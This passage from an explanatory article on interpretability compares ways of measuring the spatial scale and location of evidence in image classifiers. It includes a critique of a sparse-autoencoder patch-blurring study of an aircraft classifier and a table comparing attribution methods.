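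In one photograph, the network's result depended on both a solar panel and a swimming pool. The panel mattered at three scales, but the pool mattered only at 4 to 8 pixels, or about 0.4 to 0.8 m. A blur curve would have combined their effects. The analysis also shows that the pool could mislead the network, since it is not part of the panel.

### Blurring patches chosen by a sparse autoencoder

The methods so far start from the image, whereas *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) starts from patterns inside the network and then blurs the places where they occur. The network, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage represents each picture as a 7 × 7 grid with 768 numbers at each position.

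These numbers are hard to interpret individually because one number often responds to several unrelated things. Sharma therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the 768 numbers as 8,192 features and then reconstructs the original numbers from them. A penalty keeps most features near zero, so only a few describe each position. The reconstruction preserved 99.8% of the variance.

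Sharma chose eight features that responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 test patches with the strongest response, blurred either each patch alone or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and compared the effect with that of blurring a random patch or block in the same picture. In a separate test, Sharma left the picture unchanged and set the feature to zero inside the network.

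| Change | Fall in the right label's score | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the selected patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the block around the selected patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring the selected places did much more damage than blurring random ones. Part of the difference may be because a random patch can contain mostly sky. Random patches on the aircraft would be a stricter control.

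Sharma interprets the larger effect of the blocks as a sign that the evidence extends beyond the selected patch. But a full block has nine times the area of a patch, and the score fell about nine times as far for the selected block as for the selected patch. At random places, it fell 13 times as far for a block as for a patch. The selected patch had six times the effect of a random patch, while the selected block had only about four times the effect of a random block. The evidence does extend beyond the patch, but the block result doesn't show that the evidence outside the patch belongs to the same feature.

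Removing a single feature hardly affected the score and never changed an answer, partly because the network averages its 49 grid positions before choosing a label, so a change at one position is divided by 49. The network also has other evidence for the same aircraft, as in the earlier examples of redundant cues. Blurring a patch changes many features at once, including some at neighbouring positions, which helps explain why it does more damage.

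The paper doesn't give the blur width, so its results show where the evidence is but not its spatial scale. Repeating the test at several widths would produce separate degradation curves for landing gear, windows and struts. The random patches could then serve as a baseline for how much of each curve comes from the blur itself.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by what they show about scale and location, whether they require training, and their main weakness.

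| Method | Scale | Location | Retraining needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time blur curve | Yes, as a threshold width | No | No | Confuses size with contrast and unfamiliarity |
| Matched blur curve | Yes | No | Yes, at each blur width | Measures availability instead of use |
| Integrated Gradients | No | Yes | No | Result depends on the baseline |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | Yes, as a range of blur widths | Yes | No | Shares most problems of test-time blur |
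| Grad-CAM | No | Coarse | No | Cannot resolve small features |
| Occlusion | Only the extent of a region | Yes | No | The mask can act as evidence |
| Blur-based deletion mask | Only relative to the chosen σ | Yes | No | Leaves coarse evidence in place |
| BagNet | Upper limit on patch size | Yes | Yes, a new network | May use different features from the original network |
| Wavelet attribution | Yes, in octaves | Yes | No | Sharp edges appear at every scale |
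| Patch blur with a sparse autoencoder | Only if σ varies | Coarse | Only the autoencoder | Single features have little effect alone |
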